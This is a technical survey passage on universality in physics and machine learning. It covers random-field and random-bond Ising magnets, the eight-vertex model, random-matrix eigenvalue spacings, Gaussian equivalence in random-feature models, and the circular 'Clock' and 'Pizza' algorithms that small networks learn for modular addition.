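A rival calculation, called dimensional reduction, gave a different answer for three dimensions. MIT's lecture notes *Scaling and Disorder in the Replica formalism* trace it to a match, at every order of perturbation theory, between the random-field magnet in d dimensions and the pure magnet in d − 2. The pure Ising model orders only above one dimension, so the random-field model would order only above three. Experiments on iron zinc fluoride crystals didn't settle the dispute. Samples cooled in the field showed no long-range order, while samples cooled without it stayed ordered after experimenters turned it on. It was unclear which state, if either, was the equilibrium.

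*Lower Critical Dimension of the Random-Field Ising Model* (Imbrie, 1984) settled the question for three dimensions at zero temperature. Imbrie pointed out two gaps in the droplet argument. A droplet can have so many possible shapes that one of them might lower the energy even if each is unlikely to, and droplets can form inside other droplets. Earlier work had closed the first gap, and Imbrie closed the second with an exact formula for the lowest energy, built up from small regions to large ones. If the boundary spins point up, the probability that a given spin points down is at most exp(−C/Δ²), where C is a positive constant and Δ is in units of J. Jean Bricmont and Antti Kupiainen extended the result to low temperatures in 1988, and *Long range order for random field Ising and Potts models* (Ding and Zhuang, 2021) gave a simpler proof by extending Peierls' argument. Dimensional reduction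 had failed because it is exact only when the equations for the magnet's state have a single solution, and at low temperature they have more than one.

Aizenman and Wehr (1990), in *Rounding Effects of Quenched Randomness on First-Order Phase Transitions*, proved the two-dimensional half of the prediction. If an up phase and a down phase both existed, the difference between their free energies within a square of side L would depend on each of the L² random fields, so it would vary from sample to sample by an amount proportional to L. Its distribution would approach a normal one, which has no upper limit. But the difference can't exceed a fixed multiple of the square's perimeter, because only the spins along the boundary connect the square to its surroundings. This contradiction means the two phases can't both exist. The proof covers all temperatures and random fields, however weak. Aizenman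 and Peled (2018), in *A power-law upper bound on the correlations in the 2D random field*, added that the boundary's influence on a spin falls with distance at least as fast as a power law.

Whether random fields destroy the order also depends on the symmetry of the spins. If the spins can rotate in any direction, they can turn gradually across a wall, which lowers the wall's energy to about L^(d−2). Aizenman and Wehr proved that random fields with no preferred direction then destroy the order in up to four dimensions. In three dimensions, therefore, an Ising magnet stays ordered under weak random fields, but a magnet with freely rotating spins does not.

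### Random bond strengths

Impurities can also change the strength J of the interaction between neighbours. If J varies randomly from pair to pair but stays positive, the magnet keeps its spin-flip symmetry but loses the symmetry that made all its sites equivalent. Fisher and colleagues report that the best random crystals have transitions virtually as sharp as those of pure ones, but the exponents may differ.

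In 1974 A. B. Harris found a way to predict whether they do. At a distance t from the critical temperature, the correlation length is proportional to t^(−ν). Divide the magnet into blocks of this width. Each block has a slightly different average bond strength, and so a slightly different critical temperature. In d dimensions, averaging over the bonds in a block makes the spread of these temperatures proportional to t^(dν/2). The pure magnet's behaviour can persist only if this spread shrinks faster than t, because otherwise some blocks would be past their transition while others had yet to reach it. This requires dν > 2, which is equivalent to α < 0, where α = 2 − dν is the heat-capacity exponent.

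In the three-dimensional Ising model, α is close to zero. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) obtained ν = 0.62997097, with an uncertainty of about 0.0000001, which makes α about 0.110. Because this is positive, random bonds should change the exponents. The numerical evidence leaves little doubt about the sign of α, but the sign hasn't yet been proved. The first fully rigorous bounds, from *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (Reehorst, 2026), put ν between 0.565 and 0.690 under stated assumptions, which allows α to be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.31.

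Hasenbusch, Parisen Toldin and colleagues, in *Universality class of 3D site-diluted and bond-diluted Ising systems*, simulated magnets with randomly missing sites or bonds, on lattices up to 192 sites wide. Both kinds had the same critical exponents, which differ from those of the undiluted magnet and roughly match experiments on diluted antiferromagnets. *Universality in disordered systems* (2010) reports the same universality class for magnets whose bonds vary in strength.

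| Exponent | Pure Ising | Diluted Ising, simulated | Diluted antiferromagnets, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.630 | 0.683 | 0.69 |
| α | 0.110 | −0.049 | −0.10 |
| β | 0.326 | 0.354 | 0.350 |

The new α is negative, as Harris's condition requires. In earlier simulations, the exponents had seemed to depend on the amount of dilution. Hasenbusch and colleagues attribute this to a correction that decays only as ℓ^(−0.33) with increasing scale ℓ.

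The criterion also accounts for cases where the exponents don't change. Magnets with freely rotating spins have a negative α in three dimensions, and *Universality in the three-dimensional random bond quantum Heisenberg antiferromagnet* (2020) found that random bonds don't change their exponents. The two-dimensional Ising model has α = 0, the borderline value. *Universality aspects of the 2d random-bond Ising and 3d Blume-Capel models* (2020) reports strong evidence that random bonds add only logarithmic corrections there.

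At least one result appears to be an exception. *Critical behavior of the 3D-Ising model on a poissonian random lattice* found the pure exponents on lattices built from randomly scattered points, although the criterion seems to require new ones there. The criterion assumes that randomness in different places is independent, which may not hold on such lattices. The simulated lattices may also have been too small to show a slow change in the exponents.

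### The eight-vertex model

In 1971 Rodney Baxter solved the eight-vertex model, a two-dimensional model whose exponents vary continuously with the strength of an interaction. Each edge of a square lattice carries an arrow, and an even number of arrows must point into each vertex, which allows eight arrangements at each vertex. Physics Today's *Solution of eight-vertex model excites critical-point theorists* (1971) reported that the solution challenged the widely held principle of universality.

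Kadanoff and Wegner (1971) showed in *Some Critical Properties of the Eight-Vertex Model* that the eight-vertex model is equivalent to two Ising models joined by a four-spin interaction. Each joining term has the form −λσσ′ττ′, where σ and σ′ are neighbouring spins in one Ising model and τ and τ′ are neighbouring spins in the other. At λ = 0 the two Ising models are independent and have the usual two-dimensional exponents. For small λ, the exponents β, γ and ν are multiplied by 1 − α/2. For instance, if λ raises α from 0 to 0.1, ν falls from 1 to 0.95 and β from 0.125 to about 0.119.

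The renormalization group explains why this can happen. The product σσ′ measures the local energy of one Ising model, so the joining term multiplies two energies. The strength of this term changes with scale as ℓ^(2/ν − d). In the two-dimensional Ising model, ν = 1 and d = 2, so the power is zero and the term is marginal. Wegner recalls in *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* (2016) that the term stays marginal as λ increases, which produces a line of fixed points with different exponents. Universality then holds in a modified form. Kadanoff later found evidence that another pair of coupled Ising models, the Ashkin–Teller model, has the same exponents once the coupling strengths are matched. Theorists also conjectured fixed formulas relating the varying exponents. Falco's *Universal formulas for nonuniversal statistical models* describes proofs of some of them for small coupling.

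Two of the magnetic exponents that describe behaviour exactly at the critical temperature, η = 1/4 and δ = 15, keep their Ising values. But *Original electric-vertex formulation of the symmetric eight-vertex model on the square lattice* (2017) found that the corresponding exponents vary when the order parameter is the polarisation of the arrows. Which exponents are universal therefore depends on the quantity researchers measure.

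Kadanoff and Wegner suggested that the exponents varied because of hidden symmetries in the solvable model, which has no external fields. *Critical properties of the eight-vertex model in a field* (2016) tested this numerically by adding vertical and horizontal fields to break the symmetry. The exponents returned to their constant Ising values, except for two special combinations of the fields.

### A preferred axis

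In the Heisenberg model of a magnet, each spin can point in any direction, and rotating all the spins together leaves the energy unchanged. Real crystals often favour one axis, which can be represented by adding the term −D Σ (sᶻ)² to the energy, where sᶻ is a spin's component along that axis. *Criticality and Energy Landscapes in Spin Glasses* (2016) explains that the Heisenberg critical exponents apply only when D is exactly zero. Any positive D moves the magnet into the Ising universality class. A negative D favours the plane perpendicular to the axis and moves the magnet into the universality class of spins that rotate in a plane.

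The transition survives in each case, and the exponents change only moderately. *Heisenberg Spin Glass Experiments and the Chiral Ordering Scenario* (2009) lists the exponent γ, which describes how strongly the magnet responds to a weak field, as 1.396 for Heisenberg magnets, 1.318 for spins in a plane and 1.237 for Ising magnets.

The smaller D is, the closer to the transition experimenters must measure to see its effect. The effect of the axis is proportional to D/t^φ, where φ is a positive exponent, so a magnet with a weak preference looks like a Heisenberg magnet until t is very small. *Critical behaviour of the thermal properties of KMnF3* (2010) compares several antiferromagnets. Iron fluoride and cobalt fluoride, which have a strong preferred axis, follow the Ising model throughout the measured range. Rubidium manganese fluoride follows the Heisenberg model, and theory predicts that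 it changes to Ising behaviour only within 0.006% of the critical temperature, closer than any experiment has reached. Some changes of class are hard to detect however close to the transition the measurements are. Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues note in *Critical exponents and equation of state of the three-dimensional Heisenberg universality class* that the cubic structure of a crystal also changes the Heisenberg exponents, but by too little for most experiments to detect.

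### Predicting the effect of a perturbation

Physicists concluded that they can't say whether a result survives the loss of symmetry until they specify the perturbation and the number of dimensions. Once they have done so, they can often use the exponents of the symmetric model to calculate whether the perturbation matters. By the general rule in MIT's notes, if a uniform perturbation grows as ℓ^y, the variance of its random version grows as ℓ^(2y−d). The three-dimensional Ising model gives the following values:

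| Perturbation | Change when the scale triples | Effect on the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform field | × 15 | Removed |
| Random field (variance) | × 8.6 | Survives weak fields, with new exponents |
| Random bonds (variance) | × 1.2 | Survives, with new exponents |
| Slowest-shrinking irrelevant perturbation | × 0.4 | Survives, with the same exponents |

A factor above 1 means that the symmetric exponents stop applying close enough to the transition, but it doesn't determine what replaces them. The variance of a random field also grows at the critical point in two dimensions, where the order disappears, so physicists needed the droplet argument to tell whether the order survives. Calculations can also be wrong. Dimensional reduction held at every order of perturbation theory but gave the wrong answer in three dimensions, and it took a proof to settle the matter nine years after Imry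 and Ma's estimate.

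## Random matrices and Gaussian data: where transfer has been proved

For large random matrices and some simple learning systems, mathematicians have proved that results first derived by assuming rotation symmetry still hold without it. These theorems are the closest thing to universality theorems for neural networks, but most concern networks whose features stay fixed during training, and they describe coarse quantities such as test error.

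### Eigenvalue spacings

In the 1950s the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Nobody could compute these levels from first principles, as Erdős and Yau explain in *Universality of local spectral statistics of random matrices* (2011). Wigner treated them as the eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix with random entries. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in one of its special directions.

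A 2×2 matrix is enough to show the main effect. If the diagonal entries are a and c and both other entries are b, the gap between the two eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²). The gap closes only if a = c and b = 0 at the same time, so small gaps are rare. Now let the entries be independent and Gaussian with mean zero, with twice as much variance on the diagonal as off it. The pair (a − c, 2b) is then a random point in the plane whose distribution doesn't change under rotation, and the gap is its distance from the origin. Scaled so that the average gap is 1, the gap s has the probability density

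p(s) = (π/2) s exp(−πs²/4)

Under this formula, the Wigner surmise, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average. If the levels fell independently at random, about 10% of gaps would be that small.

Michel Gaudin, Madan Lal Mehta and Freeman Dyson later calculated the exact spacings for large Gaussian matrices and showed that the surmise was off by only a few per cent. They used a formula for the joint distribution of all the eigenvalues, which exists because rotating the coordinate axes leaves the distribution of a Gaussian matrix unchanged. Other rotation-invariant distributions have similar formulas, but only the Gaussian one has independent entries. A symmetric matrix whose entries are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, is not rotation-invariant and has no such formula.

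Mehta conjectured in 1967 that matrices of this kind have the same spacings anyway. The theorem that Erdős and Yau review confirms this for matrices whose entries have mean zero, equal variance and no extreme tails, and are independent apart from the matrix's own symmetry. As the matrix grows, the spacings away from the ends of the spectrum approach those of Gaussian matrices, at least when averaged over a short stretch of the spectrum. Erdős, Yau, Benjamin Schlein and co-authors first proved this for complex matrices with smoothly distributed entries. Terence Tao and Van Vu partly removed the smoothness condition, and the two groups then worked together to remove it completely. Real matrices required a further idea, and the hardest case was coin-flip entries.

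The distribution of spacings does depend on whether the matrices are real symmetric or complex Hermitian (equal to their own conjugate transpose). As with magnets, the result therefore holds within each class, and only some changes move a system to a different class.

### Replacing one entry at a time

A central idea in these proofs goes back to Jarl Lindeberg's 1922 proof of the central limit theorem. His method starts with a sum of N independent variables with mean zero, each of typical size 1/√N, and replaces them one at a time with Gaussian variables of the same mean and variance. Expanding a smooth function of the sum in powers of the swapped variable shows how much each swap changes the function's average. The first- and second-power terms cancel because the means and variances match, which leaves an error of about N^(−3/2) per swap. After N swaps the total error is at most about N^(−1/2),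 which vanishes as N grows.

A symmetric matrix has about N²/2 independent entries, also of typical size 1/√N, so the errors have more chances to add up:

| Moments that match | Error per swap | Error after about N²/2 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| First two | N^(−3/2) | Grows as N^(1/2) |
| First three | N^(−2) | Stays constant |
| First four | N^(−5/2) | Shrinks as N^(−1/2) |

This argument can't connect the coin-flip matrix directly to the Gaussian one. A coin flip of ±1 has a fourth moment of 1, while a Gaussian variable with the same variance has a fourth moment of 3. Erdős, Yau and their co-authors went through an intermediate matrix instead:

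1. They proved that the eigenvalues follow their expected density even over very short stretches of the spectrum. This controls how much a single entry can affect them.
2. They added a small Gaussian matrix to a matrix with independent entries and proved that the mixture already has Gaussian spacings. As the Gaussian part grows, the eigenvalues repel one another and quickly settle into a local equilibrium.
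3. They chose a mixture whose entries match the original matrix's moments closely enough for the comparison to work.

Eigenvalues repel each other even without the rotation symmetry that the original calculation needed. Erdős and Yau regard the rapid settling in the second step as the mechanism behind the universality. In this case, both the mechanism and the exact numbers carry over to matrices without that symmetry.

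### Testing a sharp boundary on other matrices

Rotation symmetry also helped researchers derive an abrupt threshold in signal recovery. Suppose a signal x has N entries, only k of them nonzero, and a device makes n measurements y = Ax, where n is less than N. Infinitely many signals fit the measurements, and a standard method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. If A has independent Gaussian entries and N is large, this method almost always finds the true signal when k/n is below a threshold that depends on n/N, and almost always fails above it.

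The proof is geometric. The set of signals whose absolute values add up to at most 1 is a high-dimensional octahedron, and A projects it into n dimensions. The fraction of signals the method recovers equals the fraction of the octahedron's faces of the relevant dimension that are still faces after the projection. Because rotation doesn't change the distribution of a Gaussian matrix, mathematicians can calculate the expected number of these faces.

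Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested whether the threshold also holds for eight kinds of non-Gaussian matrices, including matrices of random zeros and ones, matrices of mostly zeros, and random rows of Fourier and Hadamard matrices. For each kind, they tried signals whose nonzero entries were all positive and signals with entries of both signs. Most runs used N = 200, 400 or 1,600. They solved 2,948,000 problems in 16,984 settings, which took 6.8 years of processor time.

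In each setting they compared the success rate on 200 non-Gaussian problems with the rate on 1,000 Gaussian ones. They divided the difference by its standard error to get a Z-score. If the true rates are equal, about 95% of Z-scores should lie between −2 and 2. As a check, they compared Gaussian matrices with other Gaussian matrices. For the two kinds of signal, 94.4% and 96.7% of the scores fell in that range.

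Most of the non-Gaussian scores did too, but their averages drifted with n/N by more than chance would explain. Donoho and Tanner therefore rejected the hypothesis that success rates are identical at finite size. The drift shrank roughly as 1/√N. For the better-behaved matrices, adding a term that stays constant as N grows did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.75). This is good evidence that the thresholds coincide for large N, though an experiment that stops at N = 1,600 can't establish what happens in the limit.

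The largest deviations came from matrices with mostly zero entries, with some Z-scores near 20 when N and n were small. Donoho and Tanner traced them to simple linear dependencies between columns. In a matrix with 20 rows and 90% zeros, for example, about 12% of columns contain only zeros, so the measurements carry no information about the corresponding entries of the signal. With 160 rows, such columns almost never occur.

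This universality is stronger than the kind in physics, where systems share exponents but have different critical temperatures, because here the location of the transition is the same. It can't hold for every matrix, since a matrix of all ones is useless for recovery and some specially designed matrices do better than random ones. Donoho and Tanner left open which matrices share the Gaussian threshold. Mathematicians have since proved related results for matrices with independent entries, and *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (2022) studies matrices with very little randomness.

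### Networks with random features

The same replacement method works for a simple kind of neural network, the random-feature model. It has two layers, but training changes only the second. The first layer keeps its random starting weights and computes features σ(f·g) from an input g, where f is a vector of random weights and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The output is a weighted sum of these features, which aren't Gaussian even when the inputs are.

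Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that, in the limit of a large model, training and test errors stay the same if each feature is replaced by

μ₀ + μ₁(f·g) + μ₂z

where z is independent Gaussian noise. If u is a standard Gaussian variable, μ₀ is the average of σ(u), μ₁ is the average of uσ(u), and μ₂ makes the variances match. For tanh, μ₀ = 0, μ₁ ≈ 0.606 and μ₂ ≈ 0.166. As far as the errors are concerned, a tanh feature is a weakened linear signal plus some noise.

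The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), an odd function σ, and numbers of inputs, features and training examples that grow in proportion. Some of these conditions are probably stricter than necessary. In simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples, the prediction was already accurate for the ReLU function max(u, 0), which isn't odd.

The result also shows that a random-feature model of this size can't learn a target such as the square of one input. Only the linear part of a feature carries information about the input, and the square has no linear part unless the inputs are shifted away from zero.

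In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020), Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues extended the idea to more realistic inputs. They drew images from generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures, and labelled each image by applying a small random network to those numbers. They proved a version of the equivalence for one-layer generators and conjectured it for deep ones. In one test, they used a generator with about 6.3 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The equations, which depend on the images only through their covariances, closely predicted the test error of a two-layer network throughout its training.

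Both layers of that network learned, so the equivalence isn't strictly limited to fixed features. But the network had only two hidden neurons, and its labels came from an artificial rule instead of the contents of the pictures.

### Predictions for real images

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed and usually infinite set of features, and random-feature models approach it as the number of features grows. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) cites several groups that used Gaussian formulas to predict how the error of kernel and other ridge regressions falls with more training data. These groups found good agreement on some simple real datasets.

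Their own experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. They passed each image through random features and labelled it with a random linear rule plus noise of variance Δ. If there are α training examples per feature, α is above 1 and the penalty is close to zero, the Gaussian theory predicts

- training error = Δ(1 − 1/α)
- test error = Δ/(1 − 1/α)

With two examples per feature and Δ = 0.3, these are 0.15 and 0.6. The formulas use no information about the images, yet they matched the measured errors on all three datasets. A version that used each dataset's covariance also matched them with larger penalties.

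The random features were important to this success. When Pesce and colleagues used raw pixels or a wavelet transform instead, the training error still matched but the test error clearly did not. They suggest that images form clusters with different covariances, and that random features make these covariances more similar.

The random labels probably helped too, because real labels usually depend on the structure of the images. Pesce and colleagues studied this effect in a mixture of two Gaussian clusters with opposite means. If the target rule is unrelated to the direction between the clusters, a single Gaussian model predicts the errors correctly. Otherwise, the correction grows with the square of the correlation between the rule and that direction. For example, suppose there are 1.2 examples per dimension, a penalty of 0.7, no noise, and cluster means and target weights of unit length.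 By their formula, the true error is 11% below the Gaussian prediction if the target points along the line between the clusters, and about 3% below if the correlation is one half. The difference disappears as the penalty goes to zero. These results rest partly on the replica method, a technique from physics that isn't fully rigorous.

### When matching means and covariances is not enough

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, found that Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are perfectly Gaussian. They let the numbers of features and training examples grow as the square of the input dimension, which is enough for the model to learn quadratic functions. They compared a target that depends on a single direction in the input with one that spreads the same kind of polynomial over many directions. The Gaussian theory predicts the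 same errors for both.

The prediction is correct for the spread-out target because a sum of many small terms is nearly Gaussian. With the single-direction target, the model's output contains a term like (u² − 1)/√2, where u is a standard Gaussian variable. This term has mean 0 and variance 1 but is positive only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a standard Gaussian variable. The difference affects the rate of wrong yes-or-no answers but not the squared error, which depends only on means and covariances. Wen and colleagues proved that the predictions become correct again if the theory treats the special direction exactly and everything else as Gaussian.

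In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) describe such failures more generally. They consider linear models with fixed features and approximate the output for a new example x as m·x plus independent Gaussian noise, where m is the average of the learned weights over possible training sets. The output is then Gaussian only if m·x is. In one simulation with two-peaked inputs, the outputs were visibly non-Gaussian. The Gaussian theory still predicted the error when training used a squared loss, but failed once they mixed in an absolute-value loss. Their general results depend on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, so they are weaker evidence than the proofs of Hu and Lu or Wen and colleagues.

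In both cases the Gaussian approximation fails because of non-Gaussian structure in a few directions that matter for the task. Real data may often have such structure, since useful features are likely to separate examples into groups. A better approximation can sometimes account for it. For example, *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture and reports that this works for random features and generated images.

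### Features that change during training

Most of these theorems require fixed features, whereas the circles that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition networks arose through training. Pesce and colleagues cite a study by Jimmy Ba and co-authors in which Gaussian equivalence still held after a fixed number of training steps on the first layer but failed when the number of steps grew with the size of the problem. The theory may therefore not apply to a network trained long enough to form a circuit.

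Simon and colleagues similarly expect their theory of learning to describe mainly coarse aggregate statistics. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Matching test error is weak evidence that two models work the same way. The tanh network in Hu and Lu's theorem and its linear replacement make equally large errors, but the network computes a nonlinear function of its input, while the replacement computes a linear function and adds noise.

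## Modular addition and other group operations in small networks

Comparing mechanisms requires looking inside the networks, which researchers have done most thoroughly for modular addition. Most of the networks they have analysed use the kind of waves described below. Researchers disagree about whether these networks share a single algorithm and whether it extends to other symmetric tasks, such as combining permutations.

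### The algorithm

Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The calculation then has four steps:

1. **Place the inputs on a circle.** The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. **Add the angles.** Two identities from trigonometry give the point for a + b:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
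3. **Score every candidate answer c.** The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc.
4. **Add the scores for several frequencies** and choose the candidate with the highest total.

The network doesn't need to calculate the remainder separately, because p steps around the circle make k complete turns and end at the starting point. Only the second step multiplies quantities that depend on the inputs together. In the third step, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights.

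Suppose p = 7 and the inputs are 5 and 4. Their sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | Steps from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-highest answers. Adding k = 2 raises the margin to 1.60, because numbers that are neighbours on the first circle are farther apart on the second.

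Using several frequencies matters more when p is large. For p = 113, with any single frequency, the closest wrong answer scores only 0.0015 below the right one. With the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' main network, weighted equally, the gap grows to 2.41. A network could also turn a tiny gap into a confident answer by using very large weights, but their training method, like many others, penalises large weights.

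### Why waves suit the task

The addition table looks the same after a shift, so it helps if adding 1 to a number changes its internal features in the same way whatever the number is. Waves have this property because adding 1 to a rotates the point (cos wa, sin wa) by the angle w. The new cosine and sine therefore depend only on the old ones. A feature such as "a is greater than 50" lacks this property.

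Any function of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 is a constant plus a combination of these cosine–sine pairs. For p = 7, three pairs and the constant are enough to produce any seven values. A shift never mixes one pair with another, and when p is odd, no pair splits into smaller parts that shifts keep separate, so the pairs are the smallest building blocks that the symmetry allows. Turning by wa and then by wb is the same as turning by w(a + b), so combining two rotations adds the two numbers.

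The symmetry doesn't favour any particular frequency. If p is prime, multiplying every number in the table by the same nonzero m produces another correct addition table, because ma + mb = m(a + b). This changes a wave of frequency k into one of frequency mk. If training doesn't depend on how the numbers are labelled, every frequency is equally likely to appear. This is why networks trained from different random starts use the same method with different frequencies.

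### Evidence from trained networks

The main network of Nanda and colleagues passes its two inputs through an attention layer, which combines information from different positions, and then through 512 neurons. A matrix turns their activity into 113 scores. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with under 0.55% error. A weighted sum of five terms, cos(w(a + b − c)) for each frequency w, accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. Most individual neurons also closely follow a single frequency, but 79 of the 512 don't.

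To test whether the network depends on the waves, and not just whether they fit it well, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the calculation (ablation) and measured the loss, which here also penalises correct but unconfident answers. When they kept only the waves at the five frequencies in the final scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten wave patterns from the neurons' output and kept everything else, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four other random starts produced networks with three or four frequencies each, and similar deletions had similar effects.

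Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. His network has one layer of neurons that square their input. A neuron of frequency k receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are random phases. Squaring this gives

1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

The neuron's output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, multiplying by this weight produces a term ½cos(w(a + b − c)) in which the phases cancel. The other terms keep random phases, so they largely cancel when the network sums over many neurons. When Gromov trained networks of the same design from random weights, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the formula predicts how the phases in the two layers are related as well as that the weights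 are waves.

Most networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(x, 0) instead of x². In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the choice makes little difference. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23. When they replaced ReLU with |x| or x² without further training, accuracy stayed at 100%, but it fell to 3.6% with x³. ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel across neurons with different phases. The remaining |x|/2 is an even function, like x², and can do the multiplication.

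In an idealised version of this network, each neuron contributes a noisy signal about the answer. He and colleagues proved that these signals add up to a peak at a + b and, when the inputs differ, two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The highest peak determines the network's answer.

He and colleagues also explained how each neuron acquires its frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency in slightly different amounts. If these weights are small, the frequencies at first grow independently. Each grows faster the stronger it is and the better its phases in the two layers match, so a frequency that starts with a small advantage in both outgrows the others. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, and proved it for neurons that square their input, under simplified training with small starting weights. All frequencies are equivalent in the addition table, so chance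 differences in the starting weights determine which one each neuron acquires.

In their network, each of the 11 possible frequencies came to dominate some neurons, whereas the transformers of Nanda and colleagues kept only three to five of a possible 56. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) identified two changes that account for this difference. One-layer networks with a separate input unit for every number use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Adding either a trainable embedding, which gives each number an adjustable list of features, or a second layer of neurons reduces this to a handful, though McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

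### Clock and Pizza

In 2023 Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that small changes to a network can lead it to a different algorithm. They called the method described above the Clock. Transformers can carry out its multiplication in their attention layer, so Zhong and colleagues trained one whose attention was fixed and could only add its inputs, with p = 59. This network still placed numbers on circles, but it then averaged the two points:

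average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to identify the line, much like picking out a pair of opposite slices of a pizza. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is near the centre. In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, this factor reduces the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 0.08 when the inputs differ by 3. Those inputs are neighbours on the k = 2 circle, and using both circles gives a lead of 0.76.

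Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time to find out which formula the fixed-attention network followed. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They then varied attention strength from fixed to fully adjustable. At a given width, networks switched from Pizza to Clock over a narrow range of strengths, and wider networks switched at higher strengths.

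Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs had circular embeddings, and only 6% of the four-layer ones did. The test for circularity was strict, requiring the main components of the embedding to be almost pure waves. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Such curves can still be mixtures of waves, but networks don't always learn circles, even for a perfectly symmetric task.

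*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes the division into Clock and Pizza. It compares 703 networks of each of four designs by examining groups of first-layer neurons that share a frequency. Each neuron's input is roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If the two phases are equal, the group's activity forms a disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. If they are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Networks with fixed attention and those with adjustable attention both produced discs, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, produced a torus.

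*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a related paper by the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), reports that both kinds of transformer contain both motifs. Pizza-like sums appear in the first layer, and Clock-like products appear in later layers and in the output.

This is good evidence that the two designs begin the calculation in nearly the same way. It doesn't fully overturn the earlier result, because Zhong and colleagues measured how the final scores depend on the inputs, and networks with the same first-layer geometry can still differ in how strongly their scores depend on a − b. Whether such networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined.

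### From addition to permutations

The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the result usually depends on which reordering comes first, so ab and ba can differ.

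Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a), with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circular algorithm is a special case. The smallest matrix systems of this kind, called irreducible representations, correspond to the frequencies in modular addition.

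Chughtai and colleagues' main network learned to combine reorderings of five objects using two representations of those reorderings. One is +1 or −1, depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, consists of 4×4 matrices. Together they account for 85% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the standard representation from the scores raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.23, well above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing. Chughtai and colleagues reported similar results for seven groups and two architectures, although the choice of representations varied between random starts.

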